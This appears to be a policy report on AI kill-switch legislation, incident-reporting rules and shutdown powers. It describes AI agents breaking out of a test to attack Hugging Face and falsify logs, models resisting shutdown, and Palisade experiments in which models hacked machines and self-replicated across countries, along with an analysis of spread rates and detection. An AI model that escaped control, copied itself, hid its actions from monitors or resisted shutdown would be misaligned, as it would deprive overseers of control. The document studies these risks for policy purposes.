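A withdrawn model is easy to bring back because the developer still has the weights and can load them again, whereas a bank whose machines have been wiped has to rebuild them. Any lasting harm comes from what happens to people while the model is off.

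### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A *kill switch* is any prepared way to turn off a running system immediately. The bill would require the largest AI companies to have one and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

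The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means a single model, the rules would not have covered Fable 5 in its first year, when people knew least about it. Counting revenue from a company's whole family of models would avoid this, and the bill directs the department to update its definitions by rule.

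A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. It would have to consider whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

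Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended

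The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which government inspectors would then verify.

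A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

The sponsors describe a broader power than the bill creates. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill lets the secretary act only after an incident has occurred. The announcement also presents the bill as an answer to the problems behind the June order, although a user getting around a filter does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

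Waiting for an incident would have prevented an order like the one in June, which may have been a false alarm. Officials would not have to wait for a disaster, because the loss-of-control category requires no deaths or damage. But a model that could help someone make a weapon might cause no such warning incident before somebody used it.

Supporters argue that reliable shutdown controls will help companies sell AI for more demanding work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the concern that a shutdown could interrupt the businesses that use a model. The switch would also attract attackers, because anyone who gained control of it could cause the outage that fallback plans are meant to limit. Developers would need to keep it on machines that their AI agents cannot reach.

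In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their House caucus.

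### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack

The AI Kill Switch Act's four categories probably don't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, because they apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking a test. The attack is still one of the sponsors' main arguments for the bill.

A lawyer could argue instead that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents got out. The bill defines *red-teaming* (deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the whole run was a structured test that went wrong.

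The bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, was on sale but may not have passed the revenue test.

A shutdown order could not have stopped the attack, because the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it. The duty to maintain a working switch might have helped OpenAI find running versions faster afterwards, but only if that duty covered unreleased models. Anthropic's four incidents and the UK AI Security Institute's case also happened during tests.

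The exception is sensible because evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report it every time they succeeded might test less. Congress could still cover these cases by ending the exception as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

### Reporting rules in California and New York

Two states have passed laws that require reports of serious incidents, but neither law gives officials the power to order a shutdown. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

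Under the California law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

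The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and is not known to have cost close to $1 billion. The deception category is the only one that might apply. Some agents tried to falsify their logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the attempts investigators found were small and obvious, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report. The company still announced the attack within two days of its alert.

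Critics think these thresholds are too high, because regulators may learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone. The rule on stolen weights is the hardest to defend, because the theft cannot be undone, yet a developer does not have to report it until the thief's use of the model injures a person.

There is also a good case for high thresholds. Deaths and injuries are easier to establish than a model's intentions, so companies know when they must report. Lower thresholds could also give a small office more reports than it can handle. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after its incidents. If one in 100,000 had contained a minor breach of instructions, that search alone would have produced about 4,810 reports. Companies that must report whatever they find also have a reason to search less, and Anthropic found its break-ins through a voluntary search.

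Aviation handles this by separating accidents from near misses. US airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. AI regulators could do the same, and require immediate reports of stolen weights or a break-in at an outside organisation, both rare events, regardless of how much harm resulted.

Congress may overrule the states. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one sponsor proposed in November to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, but had not yet published new text.

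### The European Union's powers

The EU can already remove a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

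Unlike the American bill, this does not require an incident first. But the process may start with a discussion between the Commission and the developer, so it suits a known risk better than an attack in progress. The Commission's authority also covers only the EU market, so a developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code counts a breach even if nobody is hurt, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits its definition more easily than California's. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's research model.

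### Copies that nobody can recall

All these powers work through a company that controls the model, so they do little about open-weight models. A court could order the developer to stop offering the weights, and hosts such as Hugging Face could remove them, but neither could delete the copies on other people's machines. The same is true of stolen weights, and the thief is unlikely to obey an order to delete them.

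The AI Kill Switch Act tells the department to consider how companies distribute weights, but it does not solve the problem that a developer can shut down only the copies it runs. Lieu's argument concerns models whose weights companies keep to themselves. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he points out that "advanced closed-weight models" are the ones that have been hacking other companies. That was true in August, but open-weight models are only some months behind.

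Authorities can still make an unwanted copy harder to use. Large models need expensive chips, and most people rent those chips from a cloud company that can close their account. This does little against a government or a business with its own data centre.

### Models that copy themselves

Shutting down a model is also much harder if it can install working copies on other people's computers, because someone then has to find and disable every copy. In controlled tests, some models have resisted being shut down, but whether a model could escape by copying itself also depends on its skill.

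In May 2026, the research group Palisade measured that skill in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The group told models to break into a second computer, copy a set of weights and the accompanying software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
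|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% |

These rates leave out attempts where the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 attempts and succeeded in 7 percent of all attempts. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights on their own servers. To escape, such a model would first have to steal its weights.

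The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy reached one in Finland, and the next reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

The test conditions made copying easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had put a powerful graphics chip in every machine. They also told the models what to do, so the results do not show whether a model would try this unprompted. Nobody was looking for the copies, so the test did not measure how long they could survive.

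If each copy makes *k* attempts before someone stops it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it produces on average

*R* = *k* × *p*

new copies. The population grows only if *R* is above 1. At a 33 percent success rate, a copy needs four attempts. At 6 percent, the rate for the larger Qwen model on the third machine in another set of chains, it needs 17. A successful copy took about 54 minutes in the chain from Canada to India, so four attempts at that pace would take a little under four hours. Defenders who found each copy within an hour or two could stop the spread, but on real networks, the shortage of weak machines with suitable chips might stop it first.

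A model's size also makes its copies easier to detect. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A model with a trillion weights would take more than four hours. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect because of its size, though better hardware and methods may change that. Detection still requires somebody to be looking, and OpenAI's agents worked together for days in July before the company's security staff realised what was happening.

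Hintze also tested whether models can reproduce by training new models instead of copying their own files. Five of nine leading models wrote a short program that trained a tiny model to output the program's code, which then trained another tiny model. These tiny models could do nothing else. Even for one of the smallest real language models, passing on its knowledge this way took billions of tokens and days of computing. The new model still learned only part of that knowledge, so for now the realistic danger is a model copying its file.

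Developers have given self-copying less weight in their safety rules even as success rates have risen. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts on easy targets, so these decisions are worth reconsidering.

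### RAND's options of last resort

If copies did spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep running without human maintenance, which no known model comes close to doing.

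The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts this would ever be workable.

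Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might be impossible. One method is to have the largest networks withdraw the announcements that tell traffic where to go. Many of these networks are outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together. Another method is to turn off the central servers of the domain name system. Nine of their 12 operators are headquartered in the United States, but other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of domain names.

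Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and around 600 undersea cables. Cutting off the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines where it was already installed. The methods would also disable payments, emergency services and the network people would need to coordinate a response.

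The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needs, while another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but it remains speculative. A program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control, and Morris's experience in 1988 is a reason to distrust built-in limits on self-spreading programs.

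Officials would also need to know whose AI they were fighting. In a RAND exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was behind the attack was a key need. The same problem arose on a small scale in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

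Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most because none of the global options is dependable. He considered only options with worldwide reach, so he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. But he expects local measures to work better when officials know where the AI is running, and he recommends that governments agree before a crisis with other countries and companies on how to carry them out.
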